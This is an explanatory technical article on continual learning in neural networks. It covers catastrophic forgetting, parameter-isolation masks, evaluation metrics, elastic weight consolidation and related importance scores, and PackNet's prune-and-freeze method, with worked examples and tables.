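# Parameter isolation and mask-based methods for continual learning in neural networks

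## Forgetting in neural networks and the idea of isolating parameters

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Training sets their values. For each batch of examples, the training program computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It moves each weight a small step against its gradient and repeats the process with the next batch. Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to a network that has already been trained, usually with a smaller and narrower dataset.

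Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data streams, usually without free access to the earlier data. A network that learns task A and then trains on task B tends to lose much of its performance on A, often within a few steps. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Parameter isolation is a family of remedies that identify the weights used for what the network has already learned and prevent or slow changes to them. These methods usually use a mask, which is a list of numbers, one per weight or unit, that controls whether, or how much, each weight or unit is used in the computation or allowed to change.

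### Why a second task overwrites the first

A network with two weights is enough to show how forgetting happens. Suppose the network computes y = w₂·w₁·x, and task A requires the output 6 for the input x = 1. After training on A, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. Task B requires the output 10 for the same input. With the loss ½(y − 10)², the gradient is (y − 10)·w₂·x = −12 for w₁ and (y − 10)·w₁·x = −8 for w₂. A step of size 0.05 raises w₁ to 2.6 and w₂ to 3.4, which gives y = 8.84, and a second step brings y to about 9.93. This computation doesn't include task A's loss, so nothing keeps the weights near the values that solved task A.

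The example is extreme because the two tasks require different outputs for the same input. Real tasks usually differ in their inputs too. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues suggested that forgetting might be mild because the many small updates for a new task would largely cancel out in their effect on old tasks. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts how McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed otherwise. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the sums that involve adding one, then the sums that involve adding two. After a single pass through the second set, the network no longer answered the first set correctly.

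A network that forgets when it learns tasks in sequence can often learn all of them when their examples are mixed together, so lack of capacity is not the cause. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on twenty tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by its own fixed angle. With five passes over shuffled data, the network reached 89% accuracy. When it learned the tasks in sequence, it ended at 43% with five passes per task and 53% with one, so the extra passes made the final result worse.

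Larger models forget too. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter language model Gemma3-1B on English–French translation, and its accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell to near zero. Fine-tuning the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another had the same effect. WinoGrande offers two options per question, so guessing would score about half, and a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form, which is different from losing the knowledge. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) studied models of up to 80 billion parameters and found pronounced drift in robustness and default behaviour as well as in factual knowledge. Instruction fine-tuning caused the most drift. Preference optimization, which trains on judgements of which of two answers is better,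 caused less and sometimes restored lost abilities.

### The stability–plasticity dilemma

Stability is how well a model keeps what it has learned, and plasticity is how well it can learn something new. Freezing both weights in the two-weight network gives perfect stability but makes task B impossible to learn. If both weights can change, the network has perfect plasticity but loses what it learned for task A. This conflict is called the stability–plasticity dilemma, a term that goes back to Grossberg in 1982. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) states that the two requirements "pull on the same shared weights in opposite directions".

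Adila and colleagues go further and call the trade-off zero-sum within a model of fixed size. The rotated digits are evidence against this claim, at least for a network with spare capacity, because one set of weights can serve all twenty tasks. The difficulty is finding those weights when the old data are gone. The trade-off depends on size once the tasks together need more capacity than the network has.

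Most methods have a setting that favours either retaining old tasks or learning new ones, and tuning it on data from all the tasks would break the rule that old data are unavailable. In *A continual learning survey*, De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019) propose a way to tune it without old data. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on the new task, with no protection for old tasks, and record the accuracy. Then they train with the strongest protection and relax it until accuracy on the new task is within a set tolerance of the recorded value.

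### Isolation beside replay and penalties

Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into later training. This approximates training on shuffled data from all the tasks, which does not cause forgetting, but it requires storage and repeated computation and sometimes compromises privacy. Penalty methods keep no examples. They add a term of the form Σ ωₙ(θₙ − aₙ)² to the new task's loss, where θₙ is a weight, aₙ is its value after the earlier tasks and ωₙ estimates how much the old performance depends on it. Any weight can still change if that lowers the new task's loss enough, and De Lange and colleagues warn that over long sequences the penalty may not keep the model close enough to its old solutions. Isolation instead reserves weights for particular tasks, either by adding new parts to the network and freezing the old ones or by dividing up a network of fixed size. In the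 extreme case, each task has its own network, which van de Ven and colleagues point out makes forgetting impossible but also prevents tasks from benefiting from one another. Practical methods lie between this extreme and full sharing.

### Whether the task is known at test time

Suppose a network first learns to tell pianos from guitars and later learns to tell saxophones from violins. In the task-incremental setting, each test picture comes with its task identity, a label saying which task it belongs to, so the network only has to choose between two instruments. In the class-incremental setting, the network does not get this label and must choose among all four. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), which set out these distinctions, also describes an intermediate, domain-incremental setting. Here the network does not get the label but does not need to infer it, because the question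 stays the same while the inputs change, as when a network must recognize the same objects under new lighting.

The difference matters greatly for isolation methods because, if each task has its own weights, something must select the right ones for each input. De Lange and colleagues note that these methods typically need an "oracle" that supplies the task. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) still lists the failure to route inputs to the right subnetwork, along with exhausted capacity, as a reason why isolation is hard to scale. One can train a second component to guess the task, but that component must distinguish between tasks whose data it never saw together, which van de Ven and colleagues identify as a class-incremental problem in its own right. Where the task label is given, avoiding forgetting is a modest achievement, since training a separate network for each task would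 also avoid it. The fair test in that case is whether a method does better than separate networks for the memory and computation it uses.

### Forward masks and gradient masks

A mask can act at two points. A forward mask decides which weights or units take part in computing the output for a given task. A gradient mask decides which weights training may change, while all of them still take part in the computation. Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks*, use both, and their notation shows the division of labour. For task t the network computes with θ ⊙ mₜ, the weights multiplied one by one by that task's mask of ones and zeros. Training then follows

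θ ← θ − η · (g ⊙ (1 − M)),

where g is the gradient, η the step size and M a mask with a one for every weight that any earlier task has used. Those weights receive a step of zero.

Suppose a gradient mask freezes w₁ at 2 in the two-weight network and leaves w₂ free. The first step on task B takes w₂ from 3 to 3.4 and the output from 6 to 6.8, and training ends with w₂ at 5 and the output at 10. On task A, the network now outputs 10 instead of 6. The output depends on the product of the two weights, so freezing only w₁ did not preserve the old answer.

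Freezing both weights would preserve task A but leave no weights for learning task B. Suppose the network also has a spare weight v, initially zero, so that y = (w₂ + v)·w₁·x. If w₁ and w₂ are frozen, training on task B brings v to 2, and the output is (3 + 2)·2·1 = 10, as required. The weights task A used are unchanged, but the network now outputs 10 on task A as well, because v is part of every computation. A forward mask fixes this by switching v off for task A, which gives exactly 3·2·1 = 6, and on for task B, which gives 10. The mask would also have failed if w₂ had been trainable during task B, because switching weights on and off cannot restore a value that training has overwritten. Guaranteeing task A's original output therefore requires freezing the weights it used, applying a mask that selects those same weights, and being told which task is being tested.

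Experiments on full-sized networks support this. *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) studied models that label every pixel of a street scene. It trained them further on night or rain images while freezing the early layers, where earlier tests had located much of the damage. Freezing the first few layers barely reduced forgetting, because the shift in the network's internal signals moved to later layers. Freezing many layers reduced forgetting but also held back learning of the night images. In language models, *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the output embedding, the table of weights that turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. Freezing all of it, in a run that also replayed 1% of old data, removed 74.4% of the forgetting and reduced learning on the new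 data by 4.4%.

A network can keep its old abilities even when nothing guarantees it. Adila and colleagues duplicated units inside Gemma3-1B, rescaled them so that the enlarged model at first behaved exactly like the original, and trained only the added weights. No forward mask switched these weights off afterwards, so the model had no such guarantee, like the network with the spare weight v. Its WinoGrande accuracy still stayed within two points of the original, however many layers they enlarged. This is a good result on one benchmark, but it could only be established by measurement.

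Masks of either kind can be hard or soft. A hard mask contains only zeros and ones, while a soft mask can also contain values in between. A soft gradient mask can therefore slow changes to a parameter without blocking them. Capacity is the share of a network's parameters still free for new tasks, and it shrinks each time a hard mask freezes more parameters.

### Average accuracy, backward transfer and forward transfer

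The standard measures come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. After each of T tasks, one tests the model on all T of them and writes R(i, j) for the score on task j after training on task i. Average accuracy (ACC) is the mean of the final row:

ACC = (1/T) · Σ R(T, i), summed over i = 1 to T.

Backward transfer (BWT) compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after the model learned it:

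BWT = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], summed over i = 1 to T − 1.

A large negative BWT is catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer (FWT) asks how well the model does on a task before training on it, against the score b(i) of a network with random weights:

FWT = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ [R(i − 1, i) − b(i)], summed over i = 2 to T.

Here is an invented table for three tasks, in per cent, with b(i) = 10 throughout:

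| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | 12 | 14 |
| After training on task 2 | 70 | 88 | 20 |
| After training on task 3 | 60 | 78 | 86 |

ACC is (60 + 78 + 86)/3, or about 74.7. BWT is [(60 − 90) + (78 − 88)]/2 = −20, so accuracy on the two earlier tasks fell by 20 points on average. FWT is [(12 − 10) + (20 − 10)]/2 = 6.

Other papers use the name FWT for different quantities. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares R(i, i) with the score of a separate model trained on that task alone. If such models scored 91 on task 2 and 90 on task 3, FWT would be [(88 − 91) + (86 − 90)]/2 = −3.5. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the gain from training on the task itself, R(i, i) − R(i − 1, i), which averages (76 + 66)/2 = 71. The same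 table yields 6, −3.5 or 71 depending on the definition, so an FWT figure is hard to interpret without its formula. BWT is defined more consistently, though Kim and colleagues dispute whether scores should be taken from the model's own output layer.

Averages can also hide forgetting. A model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same ACC as one with the scores reversed, although one has forgotten the first task and the other has not learned the second. Similarly, if ten answers in a hundred on a single test change from right to wrong and ten others change from wrong to right, the score stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts the two kinds of change separately, question by question.

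A method can have a good BWT and still have low accuracy, as the results of Kang and colleagues show. On three image benchmarks, plain fine-tuning had a BWT between −0.17 and −0.45, on a scale where 1 is full accuracy, while the isolation methods PackNet, SupSup and their own WSN all scored exactly zero. On the longest benchmark, a hundred tasks of recognizing rotated handwritten characters, PackNet forgot nothing but finished with an average accuracy of 30.7%, below the 44.5% of plain fine-tuning. WSN, which learns which frozen weights to reuse for each new task, reached 87.3% at its best setting.

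## Elastic weight consolidation: scoring how much each parameter matters

Penalty methods give each weight an importance score, which sets how strongly they resist changing it. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced the best-known score in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, as part of a method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). They compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most. EWC keeps every weight trainable, so it is not a masking method, but several later masking methods use its score or an alternative to it.

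### From the old task's loss to a score

Suppose training on task A ended at the weights θ*, and training on task B shifts them by δ = θ − θ*. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates task A's loss after the shift:

L_A(θ* + δ) ≈ L_A(θ*) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient of task A's loss at θ*, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves.

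If θ* is a minimum of task A's loss, g is zero and the middle term drops out. The damage then depends only on curvature. But the Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with a billion parameters would need 10¹⁸ of them. EWC therefore replaces H with the Fisher information matrix, which requires only first derivatives, and then sets every entry off the diagonal to zero. This leaves one number per parameter, the diagonal Fisher information:

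Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y given x) / ∂θᵢ)²,

where the average runs over task A's inputs x and over labels y drawn from the model's own predictions. While training on task B, EWC minimizes

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

If two parameters have Fisher values of 100 and 1, moving each by 0.1 raises task A's predicted loss by ½ · 100 · 0.1² = 0.5 for the first and ½ · 1 · 0.1² = 0.005 for the second. The setting λ controls how much the old task counts relative to the new one. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) sets out the Bayesian form of the argument in full, where λ stands in for the number of training examples in task A.

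A model with one parameter, z, shows why a squared gradient can measure curvature. The model answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the second derivative of its loss is p(1 − p). The gradient of the log-likelihood is 1 − p if the label is "yes" and −p if it is "no". The average squared gradient, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which also equals p(1 − p). Benzing (2020) points out in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* that in a deep network the match is exact only if the model's predicted label probabilities equal the real ones.

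### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order for each task. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units for 20 passes per task. With plain training, the network lost accuracy on task A soon after the switch to task B. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved much more of that accuracy but kept the network from learning task B properly. With the Fisher weighting, the network learned three tasks in turn and stayed accurate on all of them. Earlier attempts with standard regularization had managed at most two tasks.

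They then trained agents on ten Atari games in sequence, using ten different sets of games and four runs per set. Each game added between 0 (random play) and 1 (human level or better) to the total score, for a maximum of 10. Without the penalty, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the agents learned to play several games, though they scored less than ten separately trained networks would have. The penalty was not solely responsible for these scores, because the agents also had a short-term replay memory for each game and a few game-specific parameters.

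Later results on small benchmarks agree. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original study in a paper of the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. With EWC, they found much less forgetting on scrambled and rotated digits, but slightly slower learning of new tasks. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, split ten classes of small photographs (CIFAR-10) into five tasks and supplied the task label at test time. Final accuracy was 69.5% without a penalty and up to 84.9% with EWC.

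### Observed labels and sampled labels

The definition of Fᵢ uses labels sampled from the model. Many implementations instead use the observed labels from the training data, which gives the "empirical" Fisher. The two can differ greatly. In the yes/no example, suppose the right answer is "yes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.99. The true Fisher is 0.99 · 0.01 = 0.0099, while the empirical one is (1 − 0.99)² = 0.0001, about a hundred times smaller. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) showed that the empirical Fisher does not in general capture curvature, and argued that the conditions it would need to do so are unlikely to hold in practice.

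Some popular software libraries cut a further corner. They add up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring, so that gradients of opposite sign cancel. Van de Ven compared five versions on the CIFAR-10 tasks, tuning λ for each:

| How the Fisher is computed | Final accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| All labels, weighted by the model's probabilities | 84.9 | 972 |
| The same, on 500 examples only | 84.6 | 668 |
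| One label per example, sampled from the model | 83.8 | 817 |
| The observed label (empirical Fisher) | 83.3 | 817 |
| Observed labels, squared after summing over a batch | 83.4 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.5 | 627 |

The gap between the best and worst versions is 1.6 points, with standard errors of about 0.7 on each figure, so the choice of version matters much less than having a penalty at all. The choice has a larger effect on the λ required, and on a simpler digit benchmark the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Anyone who copies λ from another paper may therefore switch the penalty off without noticing. Van de Ven recommends computing the Fisher exactly and using fewer examples if time is short.

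### Confident models and vanishing scores

The derivation assumes the model is at a minimum of the loss, but the empirical Fisher shrinks towards zero as the model approaches one and fits its examples well. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*, a 2026 paper on forecasting battery wear, reports an extreme case in which a Fisher computed after convergence left the penalty at about a ten-thousandth of the data loss, too small to have any effect. The Fisher was instead computed at the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still sizeable. This restores the penalty's effect but gives up the assumption that allowed the gradient term to be dropped.

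Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, change the calculation instead. They reverse the sign of the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities, when computing the Fisher, so that a confident correct answer produces a large gradient. On 100 classes of photographs, with 50 learned first and then five groups of ten, without task labels, this raised final accuracy from 11.4% to 66.2%. Part of this gap may reflect a weak baseline, because their experiments build on PyCIL, one of the libraries that van de Ven found to square summed gradients.

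Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, interprets the empirical Fisher differently. To first order, a shift δ changes the loss on old example n by gₙᵀδ. Squaring this and averaging over examples gives exactly the quadratic penalty with the full empirical Fisher. This interpretation treats the penalty as preserving each old example's loss, without appealing to curvature. Examples that the model already fits well have tiny gradients and contribute little to the penalty, although later training can still ruin the model's performance on them. Wiest removes this imbalance by dividing each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient at the network's output. With settings chosen on validation data, accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet-R was 2.00 points higher than with EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93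 to 3.07). This is probably a better guide than Liu and Chang's result to how much accuracy a well-tuned EWC loses because of the flaw, although the benchmarks differ.

### Parameters that act together

Keeping only the diagonal ignores interactions between parameters. For example, the two-weight network y = w₂·w₁·x with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 outputs 6 for x = 1, as task A requires. With the loss ½(y − 6)², the curvature is 9 for w₁ and 4 for w₂, with an off-diagonal entry of 6. If w₁ rises by 0.2 and w₂ falls by 0.3, the diagonal formula predicts a loss of ½(9 · 0.04 + 4 · 0.09) = 0.36, but the output is 2.2 · 2.7 = 5.94 and the real loss is only 0.002. If both weights rise by those amounts, the formula still predicts 0.36, but the output is 7.26 and the real loss is 0.79. The diagonal penalty therefore overestimates the harm from the first change and underestimates the harm from the second.

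Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same weakness in their Atari agents. They added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise scaled to be smaller on weights with high Fisher values hurt the agent's game score less than uniform noise, so the Fisher values do carry information about importance. But noise confined to directions that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher values, did as much harm as the scaled noise. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which parameters were unimportant.

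*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps some of the interactions by approximating the whole matrix as a single vector multiplied by itself, which needs no more storage than the diagonal. In the two-weight network, this would be exact because the matrix of 9, 6, 6 and 4 is the vector (3, 2) times itself. The paper argues that the approximation suits image-generating diffusion models, but most other networks lack this simple structure.

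For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested using one penalty per old task, each anchored at the weights reached after that task. Huszár showed that this counts task A twice, because the weights reached after task B already reflect the penalty for moving away from task A's weights. A consistent derivation gives a single penalty, anchored at the latest weights, with the Fisher values of all earlier tasks added together. This penalty needs the same amount of storage however many tasks there are.

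### Rival scores

Synaptic intelligence (SI), from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, scores each weight during training. At every step t it multiplies the weight's gradient by the weight's change, which approximates how much that change altered the loss, and keeps a running total:

ωᵢ = −Σ gᵢ(t) · Δθᵢ(t), and then Ωᵢ = max(0, ωᵢ) / (Dᵢ² + ξ).

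Dᵢ is the distance the weight moved over the task, and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the loss is ½hθ², a weight that moves from d to the minimum at 0 lowers the loss by ½hd². Dividing by d² leaves h/2, so the score is proportional to the curvature, whereas the empirical Fisher at the same minimum would be zero. The cut-off at zero prevents a negative total from cancelling protection the weight gained on earlier tasks, as *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) explains.

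Zenke and colleagues split the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Without protection, accuracy on the first two tasks fell to chance by the end, but with SI it declined only slightly. Benzing later found that SI works largely because of an unintended effect of noise. SI multiplies the gradient by the weight change, and both come from the same batch of examples, so the batch's random noise is squared in the product. When Benzing used this noise term alone as the score, it reached 75.1% on a sequence of CIFAR tasks, against 74.4% for ordinary SI and 72.5% for a version with the noise removed. The noise term is roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which would explain why it works. Larger batches contain less noise, and with batches of 2,048 examples SI dropped to 70.0%, while a score based directly on the square root of the Fisher information stayed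 at 74.4%.

Memory aware synapses (MAS), from Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, measures how sensitive the network's output f(x) is to each weight:

Ωᵢ = average over inputs of the absolute value of ∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ.

The formula uses no labels or loss, so it can be computed on unlabelled data, including data the model receives in use. The output is not at a minimum when training ends, so its gradients don't vanish. The formula's weakness is the squared length ‖f(x)‖². If a network's raw scores for two classes are 4 and −8, the second contributes twice as much sensitivity as the first, although its class has a probability of only about six in a million. Liu and Chang call this redundant protection because it restricts changes to weights that hardly affect the prediction.

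Two other scores take less computation and use no gradients. Weight magnitude is the absolute value of θᵢ, and later sections describe its use in pruning. In the two-weight network, it ranks w₂ = 3 above w₁ = 2, whereas curvature ranks w₁ (9) above w₂ (4), because the effect of changing one weight depends on the size of the other. Activation magnitude is the average absolute output of a unit over a set of inputs. It scores units rather than single weights, but Aljundi and colleagues derive a related score for weights by applying MAS to one layer at a time. If the units output zero for negative inputs, a weight's importance is then proportional to the average product of the activations at its two ends.

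| Score | Data it needs | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| True Fisher | Old inputs, no labels | One backward pass per example and label, or one with a sampled label |
| Empirical Fisher | Old inputs and labels | One backward pass per example |
| Synaptic intelligence | None beyond the training run | Very little, but only during training |
| Memory aware synapses | Unlabelled inputs | One backward pass per example |
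| Weight magnitude | None | None |
| Activation magnitude | Unlabelled inputs | One forward pass per example |

A penalty also requires storing two numbers per weight, its importance score and its old value. The old data can be deleted once the scores have been computed, but that is little help to someone who downloads a pretrained model without its training data. SI cannot compute scores for the original training after it has finished, and Aljundi and colleagues add that it underrates pretrained weights that a task relies on but hardly changes. Computing Fisher scores without the original data requires substitute data that resemble it.

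On easy benchmarks, the gradient-based scores perform about equally well. Benzing measured accuracies of 97.2% for SI, 97.3% for MAS and 97.1% for EWC on scrambled digits, and 74.4%, 73.7% and 73.1% on the CIFAR tasks. The differences were larger in Liu and Chang's harder tests. When they divided the 100 photograph classes into five equal tasks, MAS ended at 45.3%, EWC at 20.8% and SI at 17.8%. Using any of these scores may still be much better than weighting all parameters equally. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that the Fisher and a low-compute substitute taken from the optimizer's records both did significantly better than a uniform penalty.

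### Protecting features instead of weights

All these scores assume that it makes sense to protect individual weights, or at least individual units. But in a language model, one weight usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, therefore protect features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to only one concept each.

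Before each task, the method runs the task's data through the original model and records how active each feature is. This gives a score mᵢ between 0 and 1 for how much the task uses feature i. During training, it measures each feature's average drift dᵢ from its value in the original model and adds a penalty proportional to

(1 − mᵢ) · max(0, dᵢ − ε)².

Features that the task doesn't use can drift by up to ε without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows. A second term penalizes features that the task does use if they move too little. EWC is a special case that replaces features with weights and 1 − mᵢ with the Fisher value, sets ε to zero, and drops the second term.

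Ning and colleagues fine-tuned the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma-2 on eight tasks, from classifying opinions in Chinese to completing code. They trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are pairs of small matrices added beside the frozen weights. The average final score was 0.379 without protection, 0.509 with SI, 0.524 with EWC and 0.539 with their own method, feature protection. Feature protection's lead over EWC is within one standard deviation across training runs. On ten biomedical tasks, feature protection scored 0.501, unprotected training 0.482 and EWC 0.477. A version of feature protection that also stored internal states from 200 old examples per task did better, scoring 0.559 on the first eight tasks and 0.620 on the biomedical ones. Ning and colleagues tuned EWC and their own method but ran SI at its standard settings, so the comparison was not quite even.

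The method has a clearer advantage in storage, since it keeps a 197-kilobyte mask per task, compared with 6.5 gigabytes for EWC's scores and old parameter values. However, it needs a suitable autoencoder. The public autoencoders for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, captured only about 57% of the variation in its internal states, so Ning and colleagues trained their own.

They also measured how far protecting one task restricts another. They took the neurons with the highest Fisher scores for a task and calculated how much each feature's direction overlaps with what those neurons write into the model's internal state. Features belonging to other tasks overlapped 91–96% as much as the protected task's own features. When they protected features directly, the ratio was 43–61%. The measure favours the method because both use the same dictionary, but a ratio so close to 100% still suggests that Fisher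 scores on neurons barely distinguish one task from another.

### Why a penalty lets old tasks drift

Even with perfect scores, a penalty produces a compromise. Suppose a weight's old value is 0 and the new task's loss is ½ · 10 · (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. Adding the penalty (λ/2) · F · θ² moves the minimum to

θ = 10 / (10 + λF).

With λ = 1, a weight with a Fisher value of 100 settles at 0.09 and one with a value of 1 settles at 0.91. The important weight has moved only a little, but Huszár's single penalty is centered on this new position for the next task, so small shifts can add up. Raising λ to 100 keeps the important weight at 0.001 but also keeps the unimportant one at 0.09, where it can contribute little to the new task.

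Ning and colleagues saw this trade-off in Gemma-2. With λ = 100, EWC retained about 90% of each task's score on average, and the average score just after learning a task was 0.584. With λ = 10,000, it retained 99%, but the average score just after learning fell to 0.412. Liu and Chang saw much more forgetting when they trained a model on four tasks that combine images and text. Under EWC, accuracy on the first task fell from 67.9% to 18.7%. Their corrected importance scores raised the final accuracy to 33.6%, about half the original.

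A hard gradient mask removes the compromise because it depends only on whether a weight's score is above a threshold, so a single λ doesn't have to suit both weights. If the threshold is 10, the weight with a Fisher value of 100 stays at 0 and the other can move all the way to 1. There may be few weights to freeze, since *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) found that only a small number of weights in an image classifier had high Fisher values. But the noise tests on the Atari agents suggest that it isn't safe to treat all the others as free.

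## PackNet: freezing the weights that survive pruning

Freezing a trained network preserves its performance on old tasks, but the next task then needs other weights. *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) adds a new network, called a column, for each task. Each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below it in its own column and in all the older, frozen columns, so a new task can reuse old features without altering them. On 8 of 12 new Atari games, agents that had already learned other Atari games did better over the course of training than agents starting from scratch. Ordinary fine-tuning helped on 5 of the 12.

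Progressive networks grow quickly as columns are added. If connecting two layers takes one block of weights, the k-th column needs k blocks, one for itself and one for each older column. Ten columns need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 blocks, while ten separate networks would need ten. Rusu and colleagues found that each added column used less of its capacity than the one before, and they suggested pruning as a remedy. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that the original design cannot reclaim capacity once it is assigned to a task.

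*PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) keeps the network at a fixed size and searches for a path through it. Each layer holds ten or more small modules, and a path may use only a few of them. For image tasks, the search starts with 64 random paths, trains two briefly, overwrites the worse one with a slightly altered copy of the better one, and repeats. At the end of the task, the method freezes the best path, resets all other weights and starts a new search. Learning two digit-classification tasks in a row took PathNet 167 rounds on average, compared with 195 from scratch and 229 with fine-tuning. On Atari games, PathNet learned 1.33 times as fast as an agent starting from scratch, compared with 1.16 times for fine-tuning. But the Atari figures come from the best runs across 243 settings for PathNet and only 45 for the controls, which may explain part of the lead.

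### Train, prune, retrain, freeze

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, avoid both costs. They rely on the fact that a large trained network has many weights it can do without. For each task, PackNet goes through four steps:

1. Train the free weights on the new task. The frozen weights take part in the computation but don't change.
2. In each layer, sort the weights just trained by absolute value and set the smallest 50% or 75% to zero. This is pruning by magnitude.
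3. Retrain the surviving weights on the same task, for about half as many passes as before, to recover the lost accuracy.
4. Freeze the survivors. The zeros become the free weights for the next task.

A filter with 25 weights starts with all of them free. Pruning 60% of them after the first task leaves 10 frozen weights and 15 free ones. Training on the second task updates those 15 and uses the frozen 10 in the forward pass. If pruning then frees 5 of the 15, the other 10 are frozen for the second task and 5 remain for the third. During training, a hard gradient mask keeps the frozen weights from changing. At test time, a forward mask selects 10 weights for the first task, 20 for the second and up to 25 for the third.

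Magnitude is a crude importance score because it ignores curvature, and in the two-weight network it ranked the weights in the wrong order. PackNet can work despite this because it prunes while the task's data are still available, and retraining lets the remaining weights make up for the pruned ones. A bad score in EWC can't be corrected this way, because the harm appears only after the old data are gone.

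Retraining recovers much of the accuracy lost to pruning. When Mallya and Lazebnik added a car-recognition task to a half-pruned network and then removed 90% of the weights trained for that task, the error after retraining was 17.84%, up from 15.75% before pruning. At 50% pruning, retraining brought the error below its unpruned level on all three of their smaller tasks, probably because having fewer weights reduced overfitting. The whole procedure takes about one and a half times as long as plain fine-tuning.

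### Biases, batch normalization and the size of a mask

The masks cover the weights, but a network also has other parameters that all tasks share. A bias is a constant added to a unit's input. Batch normalization rescales each unit's signal using running averages of its mean and variance, along with a learned gain and shift. If any of these changed during task B, task A's output would change even with all of its weights frozen. A gradient mask alone can't prevent this, because the running averages change whenever the network processes training data, even without a gradient.

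Mallya and Lazebnik fix the biases and batch normalization values after pruning and retraining for the first task. Giving each task its own biases changed the errors by at most 0.1 points. Separate batch normalization values improved accuracy, but Mallya and Lazebnik kept the shared ones to save storage and keep the method simple.

For each weight, PackNet stores the number of the task that first kept it. The mask for task t selects all weights numbered t or lower, because each task also uses the weights that earlier tasks froze. Numbering N tasks takes log₂(N) bits per weight, rounded up, whereas a separate binary mask for each task would take N bits. Four tasks therefore need 2 bits per weight, which adds one sixteenth to the size of a network with the usual 32-bit weights. The original code used 8 bits per weight because no smaller data type was available, so the published sizes assume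 tighter packing than the code used.

### How the capacity runs out

If PackNet prunes a fraction p of the newly trained weights after every task, task k keeps (1 − p) · pᵏ⁻¹ of the network, and pᵏ remains free. With 75% pruning, the shares are:

| Task | Weights it keeps | Still free afterwards | Weights its mask selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 18.75% | 56.25% | 43.75% |
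| 3 | 14.1% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 31.6% | 68.4% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 5.6% | 94.4% |

Each task has three quarters as many free weights available as the one before. In theory the free pool never reaches zero, but it soon becomes too small to be useful. In a network with 134 million weights, the fiftieth task would keep about 25 of them. This helps explain PackNet's low accuracy on the hundred tasks of handwritten characters.

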